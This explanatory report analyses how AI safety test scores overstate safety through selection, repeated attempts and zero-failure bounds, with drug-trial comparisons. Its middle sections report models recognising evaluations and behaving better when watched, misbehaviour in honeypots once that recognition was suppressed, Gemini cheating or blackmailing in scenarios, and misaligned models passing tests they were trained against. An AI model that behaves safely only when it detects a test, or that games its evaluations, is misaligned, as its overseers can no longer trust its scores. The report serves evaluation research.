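Reusing a battery repeats part of the noise, because the prompts stay the same and a model that happened to get easy ones gets them again. But the model's answers can change from run to run. Broadwater gave four models about 90 prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the longer test, so some prompts that had looked safe were not. Rerunning a battery can therefore reveal some failures, but only on the prompts it contains.

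If w is the variance of the noise common to both tests, the survivors' second scores are still too good by (w/S)·h(a), even before anyone selects on them.

| Noise variance shared by the two tests | Survivors' average on the second test | Their true rate | Inflation left | Share that pass again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh prompts) | 3.92% | 3.92% | 0 | 39% |
| Half | 3.38% | 3.92% | 0.54 | 57% |
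| All (exact repeat) | 2.84% | 3.92% | 1.08 | 100% |

A high pass rate at the second gate could therefore mean either that the first gate screened out unsafe models or that the second gate largely repeated the first gate's tests.

The same reasoning applies to gates that test different things, such as refusals and privacy. Scores on the two may be correlated because some models really are safer in both respects. In that case, selecting on refusals also yields models with better privacy, and their privacy scores are not inflated until the developer selects on those too. But the scores may also be correlated because the same automated grader marked both tests, or because staff wrote both sets of prompts from the same templates. A model that was lucky on the first test then tends to be lucky on the second. A reader cannot tell these cases apart from the correlation alone and has to know how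 the developer built the tests.

### Repeated attempts

A lucky release is less likely when a model must pass more fresh gates and more likely when it gets more attempts at one gate. The model with a true rate of 5% has a 7.9% chance of passing one gate on a single attempt and a 0.6% chance of passing two fresh gates in a row. If the developer allows it up to ten attempts at one gate, with fresh prompts each time, it has a 56% chance of passing at least once.

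That model's passing score averages 1.87 points too good whether it passes on the first attempt or the tenth, because each attempt is a new draw. However, extra attempts make the pool of released models less safe on average, because more of the less safe candidates get through. The next table applies this to all the candidates in the running example, assuming that each one stops at its first pass and that the developer publishes that score.

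| Attempts allowed | Share that pass | Measured rate of passers | True rate of passers | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.84% | 3.92% | 1.08 |
| Up to 10 | 54% | 2.97% | 4.36% | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 3.09% | 5.00% | 1.91 |

The published scores barely change from row to row. With unlimited attempts, the gate filters out no models, yet the average passing score is still 3.09%. An outsider could not detect the reruns from these scores and would have to get the number of attempts from the developer.

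The last row also matches the integral in Erdmann and colleagues, which weights each true effect by how common it is among all drugs that enter phase II, not just those that go on to phase III. For the running example, that integral gives 1.91 points, while the one-gate formula gives 1.08 for candidates that pass on a single attempt.

Retraining between attempts makes the inflation harder to calculate. A later pass partly reflects real improvement if retraining made the model safer, but if it changed the wording of the model's answers and not its safety, the retrained model is just making another attempt. The gate's scores alone cannot distinguish these cases.

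### Zero failures

For the most serious harms, a developer may require a candidate to give no unsafe answers. If the candidate gives none in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. A model that fails at rate p gives n safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is very nearly 3/n. For zero failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1%.

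The bound holds for one candidate tested once. A candidate that fails 1% of the time passes such a gate with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If ten such candidates take the test, or one candidate takes it ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 39.5%, assuming independent results. A developer who then reported "zero failures in 300, so the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence" would be claiming a 5% error rate for a procedure whose error rate is almost 40%.

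The table extends this to other cases. Kaur calculated the single-candidate figures for the three larger batteries.

| True failure rate | Trials | One candidate shows zero failures | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 1% | 520 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.1% | 520 | 59.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | 12.2% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.7% | 6.5% |

A developer can adjust for the number of candidates. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass below 5% for ten candidates that each fail 1% of the time, the battery needs 525 trials instead of 299. With 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate, adjusted for ten candidates, is about 1.7%. If the candidates take the same battery, their results tend to be correlated, so the chance that at least one passes is below the 39.5% calculated for independent results, and the adjusted bound is conservative.

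The trials must also be independent. In adversarial testing, one expert may send a hundred messages, each based on the model's last reply. Kaur counts that as a single trial, since a new trial would mean starting again with a different tester or random seed. Three such campaigns without a failure are three trials, not 300, and put an upper bound of 63% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Groups of similar prompts cause a milder version of this problem because they make a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate.

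The probability that a model is unsafe also depends on which candidates the developer submitted to the gate, so the bound does not measure it. Suppose half the candidates fail 0.1% of trials and half fail 1%. About 6% of the candidates with zero failures in 300 trials will have the higher failure rate. If nine in ten candidates have the higher rate to begin with, that share rises to 37%, although the published result is the same.

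### When inflation is negligible, and when the formulas fail

Inflation is small if nearly every candidate passes, as in the first row of the pass mark table. It is also small if the noise is much smaller than the real differences between candidates. In the running example with 10,000 prompts, inflation would be about 0.09 points. It is zero if the result could not have affected the model's progress, however noisy the test.

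Correcting an estimate that needs no correction can make it less accurate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomised experiments, found that the uncorrected estimate often had the lowest average error when one option was clearly ahead, because the corrections added noise. It therefore helps to compare a gate's calculated inflation with the margin that matters to the decision. An inflation of 0.09 points hardly matters if the limit is 5% and the score is 3%, but it could matter a great deal if the limit is 0.1%.

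The bell curve becomes unreliable once passing candidates typically give fewer than about ten unsafe answers, because it treats scores as continuous and symmetrical, although a count of failures cannot go below zero. Suppose the true rates average 0.5% with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, with most candidates below the average and a few well above it. If the developer requires zero failures in 300 prompts, the one-gate formulas give the passers an average measured rate of −0.37% and an average true rate of −0.02%, both impossible.

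The remedy is to work with the counts directly. If the true rates follow a beta distribution (a common choice for proportions) with the same average and standard deviation, about 40% of candidates pass, and their true rates average 0.2%. Their measured rate is zero, so the inflation is the whole 0.2%. This result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, especially on how many candidates are much worse than average, which few developers have tested enough models to know.

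For the rarest failures, a clean test result provides little evidence, even when its effect is calculated exactly. Zero failures in 520 prompts should multiply the odds that a model fails 0.1% of the time, as opposed to 0.05%, by only 0.77. Kaur also considers a battery of 100,000 independent prompts. A candidate that fails about 0.0014% of the time would have about a 25% chance of giving no unsafe answers, and one with half that rate about a 50% chance, so a clean result would roughly halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. If the developer is worried about a lower rate than that, the two chances are closer together and a clean result would reduce the odds by less than half. The developer would then need some other kind of evidence to tell such candidates apart.

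## Telling a lucky pass from a model fitted to the test

The inflation formulas assume that luck is the only reason a passing score overstates a model's safety. There are three other possible reasons, and correcting for luck does not remove them. Training may have fitted the model to the particular items in the battery, or more broadly to that kind of test. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in real use.

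Luck and fitting to the test items leave the true failure rate higher than the measured one. The other two causes can lower both rates. When they do, the score is accurate for that kind of test, but the model still does worse once people use it.

### What each cause leaves behind

A lucky pass doesn't reflect a change in the model, so the neighbouring snapshots show no improvement and the score tends to worsen on fresh prompts.

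A model becomes fitted to the test when the test prompts leak into its training data, or when staff adjust it until it stops failing on those prompts. Its score then stays high however often the developer repeats the test, and later snapshots also do well because they share the training. The score drops on new prompts, and often on reworded versions of the old ones.

Fresh prompts from the same writers, in the same format, will not expose a model that has learned to pass only that kind of test. Such a model might refuse every single-message request for weapons advice but still give that advice over a long conversation. To detect this, a developer needs a test with a different format, author and grader. Even that test may miss the problem if the model recognises that it is being tested.

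| Cause | Would fresh prompts of the same kind reveal it? | Would a new kind of test? | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on the sampled prompts | Yes | Yes | Neighbouring snapshots score worse |
| Fitting to the items | Yes | Yes | Reworded prompts draw more failures than the originals |
| Fitting to the kind of test | No | Yes, if it is different enough | The model loses more ground on the new test than comparison models do |
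| Recognising the test | No | Only if the model takes it for real use | Remarks about being tested; different behaviour in more realistic scenarios |

Real use can expose all four, but only if failures are common enough for someone to notice, and by then they may have done harm. It also shows only that the model is worse than its score, not why.

### How big a fall luck can explain

Models that passed by luck and models fitted to the test items both tend to score worse on a fresh sample, so they have to be distinguished by how much worse they score. In the running example, a model that scored 2.84% at the gate has an expected true rate of 3.92%. If luck is the only problem, its score on 475 fresh prompts has a 95% chance of falling between about 1.5% and 6.3%.

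A fresh score of 5% therefore needs no further explanation. A score of 8% would be more than three standard deviations above the expected value, so the developer should search the training data for prompts from the battery.

This check misses small amounts of fitting. If fitting had hidden two percentage points of the model's failure rate, the expected failure rate on fresh prompts would be 5.9%, still within the range for luck. Testing ten passing models, each on its own fresh prompts, would make fitting of that size detectable, because luck alone would put their average failure rate between about 3.2% and 4.7%.

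### Discarding failures or training on them

Luck alone can make a pass misleading, or the model may also have been fitted to the test. Which of these applies depends largely on what the developer does after a failure. In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott made this point with a small calculation about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

Suppose 10% of a developer's ideas for training a model would produce an aligned one. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model using it, and tests the model once at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea, repeating until a model passes.

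Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 would give aligned models, and 90 of those models pass the test. The other 900 would give misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too. So half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same result, because multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the test's likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 gives even odds.

Now suppose the developer also penalizes the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has a misaligned model that passes close to it in the space of possible model settings. Training can then make a small change that gets the model to pass but leaves it misaligned. If this always happens, every model passes and a pass carries no information.

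| Models | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ideas | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those that pass when the developer discards failures | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Those that pass when the developer trains against the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement. Nobody can be sure how a penalty would steer training, and MacDermott called 10% only the probable answer.

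MacDermott imagines a rich person who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker and tests people by asking them to translate one sentence. This works fairly well if the rich person stops strangers in the street, but not if they put up a poster advertising the sentence and the prize, because then anyone can look up the translation on the way.

The calculation also shows that a model can pass a good test that nobody has trained against and still have only a 50% chance of being aligned. A reader might assume the chance is 90% because the test is "90% accurate".

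It also depends on testing each model only once. If the developer gives failed models a second try, and the test's errors are independent between runs, 99% of aligned models and 19% of misaligned ones pass. The aligned share of passing models then falls to 37%. With unlimited tries, the share returns to 10%, the same as if the developer had trained against the test.

### Objections to the argument

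One commenter doubted that training ideas succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose these are equally likely, and that 19% of ideas work in the easy case and 1% in the hard one. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence for the hard case. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 28% chance of being aligned. The number of discarded models therefore matters to a reader even when the developer handled each of them properly.

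MacDermott acknowledged another difficulty, that real developers do not draw ideas at random. They use past scores to choose what to try next, as Anthropic did when it used tests of early Claude Opus 4 snapshots to inform further training. They also tend to look for the best score they can get instead of stopping at the first pass. MacDermott thought this was still much closer to random sampling than to training on the test, and noted that machine learning researchers do overfit to the data they use to compare models, but far less than to their training data. His view seems right for a few rounds of choice but is less reassuring after hundreds.

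The assumed numbers may also be too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas give an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, then passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. MacDermott accepted this. Several weak tests could in principle add up to a strong one, but a model would have to pass seven such tests to get past 50%, and their errors would have to be independent, which they aren't when tests share a grader or a style of prompt.

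The most substantial reply held that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the product of two things:

**odds of alignment after a pass = (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one does) × odds of alignment before the test**

Training on the test may ruin its ability to detect misaligned models but make the model more likely to be aligned in the first place. If it made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would have a 60% chance of ending up with an aligned model, against 50% from discarding failures. The reply suggested that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good behaviour and may keep the values it picks up. Discarding failures also takes an average of between five and six full training runs to get one pass, under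 MacDermott's assumptions, and few developers could afford that for a frontier model.

The reply is sound advice on building a model, but it doesn't make the score evidence of safety. In the 60% case, all of the confidence comes from believing that the training works, and the pass adds none. A reader who learns that a developer trained on a test, or on something very like it, should judge the model by other evidence.

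### How the conditions of a test change the score

Scores vary a good deal between kinds of test for reasons unrelated to fitting, which makes it harder to detect a model fitted to one kind of test by trying it on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured this variation by putting six leading models through four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, the software that wraps a model to make it an agent. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

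In a smaller follow-up, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 points on the bias questions and 19.6 points on the sycophancy questions. Software graded the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option, while an AI judge graded the open-ended answers. The gaps therefore reflect the combined change in format and grading, and do not show that the models became safer.

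Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the overall results. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, partly because it dropped the answer options when it split the questions. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

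Gringras also estimated how reliably one combined safety score would distinguish between models, and got 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the true reliability is largely unknown, and a developer could hardly base a release decision on such a score.

The choice of grader alone can determine whether a study finds an effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in five framings and looked for changes from the plain version. Of 140 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant when an AI judge graded the answers, but only one was when they were graded by searching for refusal keywords.

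These effects are several times larger than the one-point inflation in the running example, so a worse result on a new kind of test means little without comparison models that no one selected or trained on either test. Suppose the selected model's failure rate rises from 3% on the gate to 9% on the new test, while the comparison models' rate rises from 5% to 7%. The new test is about two points harder, which leaves four points of the selected model's rise unexplained. Luck at the gate would typically account for about one of those points, and fitting or recognition could account for the other three. However, models can differ as much as Opus and Llama do, so it is risky to rely on one new test or a few comparison models.

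### Recognising the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of its tests is well documented, partly because the model remarked on them so often. Anthropic's September 2025 system card reports that it called the scenario a test, or refused on those grounds, in about 13% of transcripts from an automated auditor, an AI agent that plays out scenarios with the model under test. The card also includes results from two outside groups that tested early snapshots. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unprompted remarks about being tested in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12% in other models, but could not rule out that recognition explained part of the result.

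Anthropic did not fully know where the habit came from, but suspected the cause was that it had widened its safety training to cover behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests. If so, fitting to the kind of test and recognising the test were partly the same problem.

To find out how much recognising a test affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic picked 14 patterns in its internal activity that seemed to represent ideas such as fiction or being tested. It suppressed them one at a time while the model went through 100 honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. Without suppression, the model mentioned the test in over 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none. Suppressing some of the patterns made it misbehave more often, up to 8–9% of the time. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour.

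By the rule of three, no failures in 100 independent trials would put the failure rate below about 3%. That bound doesn't cover situations the model takes to be real, and here the suppressed rate of 8–9% was well above it. But that rate is the highest result from 14 patterns, so the winner's curse applies to it as well. Most of the other patterns gave between 0% and 5%.

Suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in a 50-prompt test of research sabotage, but left it at zero in a test of financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved. Even with recognition suppressed, it misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

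People disagree about what the suppression results show. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a November 2025 talk by Apollo's Hobbhahn, says the honeypot results are what one would expect if the suppressed features helped cause the good behaviour. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) found neurons involved in both recognising tests and refusing requests, so an intervention aimed at recognition may weaken refusal directly. Anthropic had thought a similar overlap unlikely but could not exclude it. The suppression experiment is good evidence that the honeypot score was fragile, but weaker evidence of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

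### When the model says nothing

A model may notice a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the main model's written reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. The model still showed the habit 7 points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model treated the same way showed it 65 points more often.

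Something similar may happen without deliberate training. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 to translate the model's internal activity into text. The tool found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned it. The tool also found such signs in about 4% of real conversations, so rates just above 5% are barely distinguishable from its errors.

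A fall in the number of remarks about being tested is thus poor evidence that a developer has solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted remarks than Sonnet 4.5, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. The number has not fallen steadily either. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models.

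A model that seems to recognize tests may instead be reacting to their format. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. The best scored 0.71, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and people score 0.82. When the team included real requests that looked like benchmark questions and tests that looked like casual chat, several of the better models dropped to about the level of guessing. A more natural format could change such a model's safety score even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

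### Recognition can also make a model look worse

Models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined Gemini in three sets of scenarios that pressured it to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. Gemini acted unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly identified the scenario as artificial as it did overall. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a role-play without consequences. The researchers did not show that these beliefs caused the behaviour.

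*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found the same split in another model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its safety.

In the framing experiment by Nayan and colleagues, telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered harmful compliance from 18.0% to 13.2% on average, as one would expect if models behave better when watched. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average but raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model.

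A reader who learns that a model recognised a test cannot correct for this by adding a few points to the model's failure rate. Google DeepMind concludes that alignment tests often give neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. It still sees value in suppressing recognition after a perfect score, because any misbehaviour that appears is worth reporting even if the intervention may have caused it. The same experiment is much less useful after a bad score, because any improvement may only be a side effect of the suppression, which would be weak grounds for clearing the model.

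## How far results fall between drug trial phases, for benefit and for safety

Drug trials have a public record of repeated measurements, which AI models lack. Researchers have collected well over a hundred cases in which a treatment was tested in an early trial, usually phase II, and then in a larger phase III trial. Most involve cancer treatments, and the evidence about benefit is far stronger than the evidence about safety.

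### The same treatment tested twice

In *Comparison of Outcomes of Phase II Studies and Subsequent Randomized Control Studies* (2005), Zia, Siu and colleagues found 181 phase III trials of chemotherapy in advanced solid tumours published between July 1998 and June 2003. Of these, 43 used exactly the same regimen as an earlier phase II trial. The response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, was lower in phase III in 81% of cases, and the average fall was 12.9 percentage points. Only 12 of the 43 phase III trials (28%) were positive.

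In one research group's work on the drug ifosfamide, summarised in *Abstracts of Papers Presented at the Connective Tissue Oncology Society 4th Annual Scientific Meeting*, response rates fell three times when a treatment was tested again. In a 1982 trial, 25% of 38 patients responded. When the group used the same regimen again in a 1992 trial, as the comparison treatment, 5% of 49 patients responded. The 1982 result had encouraged the group to combine ifosfamide with another drug, doxorubicin. The combination had a response rate of 34% in 203 patients, then 28% in 297 patients in phase III. A version with more doxorubicin reached 46% in a pilot study and did substantially worse in a randomised trial. Chance could easily explain the fall from 34% to 28%, but it could explain the fall from 25% to 5% only if the first trial was unusually lucky.

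Liang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of treatment effect from randomised controlled phase II trials and subsequent phase III trials*, matched 57 phase II cancer trials to phase III trials of the same regimen in the same setting and compared their hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate at which patients on the new treatment die or get worse, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so lower is better. The study included only phase II trials with a randomised comparison group, whereas many phase II cancer trials give every patient the new treatment and compare the results with those of past patients.

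The phase II hazard ratios averaged 0.74 times the phase III ones for cancer progression and 0.73 times for death. A treatment that cut the rate of progression by 10% in phase III would typically have appeared to cut it by about 33% in phase II. Fifteen of the phase III trials (26%) were positive. Only a positive phase II trial predicted a positive phase III trial, so phase II was a useful gate even though its results exaggerated the benefit.

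Newer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours show a similar gap. *Comparison of efficacy discrepancy between early-phase clinical trials and phase III trials* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 51 matched pairs of trials of these drugs. The odds of a response were 1.66 times higher in the early trial than in phase III. For a drug with a 30% response rate in phase III, that corresponds to about 42% in the early trial. Phase II trials also systematically overestimated benefit in rheumatoid and psoriatic arthritis, according to an analysis described in MedUni Vienna's *Phase II trials as a hurdle in drug licensing*.

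### Which drugs go on to phase III

Selection would produce a fall in results between phases only if companies use phase II results to decide which drugs to continue. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) measured how strongly those results influence the decision in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*. They used 12,621 results for the main outcomes of 4,977 phase II and phase III trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry.

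In company-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase II results were statistically significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. In trials with other sponsors, such as universities and government agencies, the share was almost the same in both phases (34.7% and 34.8%).

This is consistent with the matched pairs, in which results got worse, because the phase II figure covers every drug companies tested, whereas the phase III figure covers mostly the drugs they chose to continue. Phase III trials also enrol more patients, which lets a smaller effect reach statistical significance. Similarly, a group of AI models that passed one gate can have a high pass rate at the next even if the typical model scores worse than it did the first time.

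To link the phases, the team read the protocols of the phase II trials, identified the main drug in each and looked for a later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. Each extra unit of the phase II z score, which measures how many standard errors a result is from no effect, raised the odds that a trial led to phase III by about 39%. The team then gave more weight to the phase II results that were more likely to lead to phase III, and measured how much this weighting alone raised the share of significant results.

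Selective continuation explained just over half of the rise across all companies, but about 85% for the ten largest and only about 29% for smaller ones. Among the smaller companies, the number of phase III results also jumped just past the significance threshold, which suggests that some of them withheld results that fell short.

The method assumes that a drug will have the same z score in phase III, on average, as in a similar phase II trial. But regression to the mean lowers the phase III score, and a larger trial raises it. The study is therefore good evidence that companies select on phase II results, but it does not measure how far the selected results fall.

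Selection can also be too weak to be useful. *A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization in Phase II Oncology Trials* (Grayling, Dimairo and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis by Maitland and colleagues of every phase II trial of a cancer drug combination published in 2001 and 2002. Researchers had judged 72% of the trials successful, but the likelihood that a later trial would show an important gain within five years was 3.8%.

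The winner's curse is probably not the main reason for this, because a gate that lets 72% of candidates through inflates their scores far less than one that lets 16% through. It's more likely that few of the combinations offered an important gain and the gate was too lenient to exclude the rest. Some combinations may also have missed a further trial for lack of money or interest. The 3.8% is therefore a poor measure of shrinkage, though it is still a reason to be wary of gates that most candidates pass.

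### Separating selection from other causes

In Healio's *Success of phase-2 trials not accurate predictor of phase-3 trial outcome* (2006), a medical news report, Zia gave several reasons for the 12.9-point fall. Chance can put a phase II response rate far from the true one, especially in a small trial. Doctors may also unintentionally enrol many patients with a good outlook in phase II. Finally, better scans and more frequent independent review may have ruled out some apparent responses by phase III.

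Zia's remaining reason was that phase II trials generally calculate the response rate among patients whom the researchers could assess, while phase III trials include everyone enrolled. Suppose a trial enrols 40 patients, can assess 34 of them and sees 14 responses. The response rate is 41% by the first method and 35% by the second, a six-point fall that has nothing to do with chance. An AI developer creates the same problem by leaving out prompts on which the grader gave no verdict.

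The formulas for a single gate give a rough estimate of how much luck could contribute to the fall. Suppose each phase II trial has 40 patients and response rates are around 35%, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Suppose also that the 30% of regimens with the best results go on to phase III, close to the share in the registry study. If half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between regimens, the selected scores will be about 6 points too high. If all the regimens are equally effective, they will be about 9 points too high. In both cases, other causes would have to explain the remaining several points of the fall. But with only 20 patients per trial, luck could explain nearly all of it.

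If chance matters this much, larger phase II trials should predict phase III results better. Healio reported that each additional 10 assessable patients made a positive phase III trial 1.18 times as likely, but in their published abstract, Zia and colleagues describe only a trend that was not statistically significant.

The matched comparisons differ in how many of these causes they can exclude.

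| Study | Matched on | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zia and colleagues | Drug regimen | Patients' outlook, lack of a comparison group in phase II, scans, which patients count |
| Li and colleagues | Regimen, type of cancer, number of earlier treatments | Other rules about who can enrol, lack of a comparison group in early trials |
| Liang and colleagues | Regimen and setting, with a randomised comparison group in both phases | Finer differences in patients and in how trials were run |

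Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence for selection. If a randomised trial enrols patients with a good outlook, they tend to end up in both groups, so their outlook mostly cancels out and can't explain much of the drop in benefit. Looser reading of scans can't explain much either, because the effect on deaths, which are counted without scans, shrank as much as the effect on progression. The most likely main cause is that companies continued, and journals published, the treatments with the best early results.

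Differences in which patients were enrolled may also contribute to the gap between early and phase III results, because a treatment may work better in some patients than in others. Li and colleagues recorded more than 20 eligibility rules and found that only one, the exclusion of patients with autoimmune disease, was significantly linked to the gap. The gap was wider when the early trial excluded these patients and the phase III trial did not. The team adjusted for testing many factors, but a single significant result from a long list still needs confirmation.

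Evidence is mixed on whether a comparison group makes phase II trials more reliable. Grayling and colleagues found that 72.7% of recent single-arm trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 28.2% of randomised ones. That could mean single-arm trials are too easy to pass, for example because researchers set too low a benchmark from past patients. They also cite a simulation in which modest changes in the mix of patients made false positives two to four times as common in single-arm trials. But they cite another study, of targeted cancer drugs, which found that randomisation in phase II did not make a positive phase III trial more likely.

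None of these studies includes phase III trials of drugs that did badly in phase II, which would be the most direct test of whether luck affects phase II results. If it does, those drugs should do better in phase III. Companies have little reason to pay for such trials, and it would be hard to justify enrolling patients in them.

### What the planners of phase III trials expected

Before a phase III trial starts, its planners choose the size of benefit the trial should be able to detect. *Expected versus observed effect sizes for survival endpoints in phase 3 oncology trials* (2025) compares these expectations with the results of 111 cancer trials published in 2023. The average hazard ratio was expected to be 0.66 but was 0.72. Of 143 results, 82 (57%) were weaker than expected.

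The study covered ten journals. In the five with lower impact factors, 59 of 84 results (70%) were weaker than expected. Subtracting these from the total leaves 23 of 59 (39%) in the five with higher impact factors. This may be because leading journals prefer trials that beat expectations. Someone who read only those journals would conclude that planners were, if anything, too pessimistic.

The gap was wider in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. *Optimism Bias in Contemporary National Clinical Trial Network Phase 3 Trials*, by Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues, reviewed 108 trials with 98,200 patients. In the trials that reported hazard ratios, the observed ratio was typically 1.26 times the planned one, so a trial that planned for 0.70 would typically observe about 0.88. The multiple was 1.09 for trials with a significant result on the main outcome and 1.30 for the others.

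Neither study measures how far results fall from phase II, because planners don't always base their expectations on those results. In 77% of the trials that Zakeri and colleagues reviewed, the protocol gave no reason for the size of the planned effect. Some planners may have discounted a promising phase II result, while others may have picked whatever effect would make the trial affordable. The shortfall is evidence of optimism, but selection is only one possible source of that optimism.

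### The 3+3 rule as a safety gate

Phase I cancer trials, where doctors look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, are the drug trial stage most like an AI safety gate. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs*, describe the long-established "3+3" rule. Under this rule, doctors give a dose to three patients and watch for side effects that the trial plan defines as dose-limiting, usually during the first cycle of treatment.

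If none of the three patients has such a side effect, the trial moves up to the next dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has one. If two or more patients at a dose have such a side effect, the trial stops and the next lower dose becomes the recommended maximum.

Let p be the chance that the dose harms a patient, and q = 1 − p the chance that it doesn't. Then:

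**chance of passing = q³ + 3pq⁵**

Let p be the chance that a dose harms a patient, and q the chance that it doesn't. The dose passes if the first three patients are all unharmed (q³), or if exactly one of the first three is harmed (3pq²) and the next three are not (q³). For a dose that truly harms 30% of patients, the chances of these two outcomes are 0.343 and 0.151, so the dose passes 49.4% of the time.

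A dose can pass with only two results, 0 of 3 patients harmed or 1 of 6. When the 30% dose passes, the result is 0% about 69% of the time and 16.7% about 31% of the time. The measured harm therefore averages 5.1%, about 25 points below the truth. (Pooling the patients from all such passes, instead of averaging the measured rates, gives 7.8%.)

| True share of patients harmed | Chance of passing | Average measured harm when the dose passes | Inflation, in points |
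|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 20% | 71% | 4.6% | 15.4 |
| 30% | 49% | 5.1% | 24.9 |
| 40% | 31% | 5.0% | 35.0 |
| 50% | 17% | 4.5% | 45.5 |

Among doses that pass, the average harm rate observed in the trial is between 3% and 5%, whether the dose actually harms 10% of patients or 50%. The observed rate is therefore almost useless as an estimate of harm. Knowing that a dose passed is slightly more informative, because a dose that harms 10% of patients is 1.8 times as likely to pass as one that harms 30%.

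The rule is less reckless than these figures suggest, because it is meant to find a dose that harms roughly 20% of patients, which the designers of these trials accept for cancer drugs. But it would be a mistake to report the passing result as the rate of harm. By the logic behind the rule of three, three unharmed patients cannot exclude a true rate as high as 63%.

Some trials use a variant that lets doctors return to a lower dose and requires at least six patients to have taken the final dose. A dose that harmed none of its first three patients may then have to be tested on three more. The 30% dose has a 42% chance of harming at most one patient in six, and when it does, the measured harm rate averages 12%. The extra patients remove only about seven of the 25 points of inflation because their results also help decide whether the dose passes.

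### Safety surprises in phase III

The US Food and Drug Administration's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials had Divergent Results* (2017) describes promising drugs, vaccines and medical devices that later disappointed. The phase 3 trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in the other seven.

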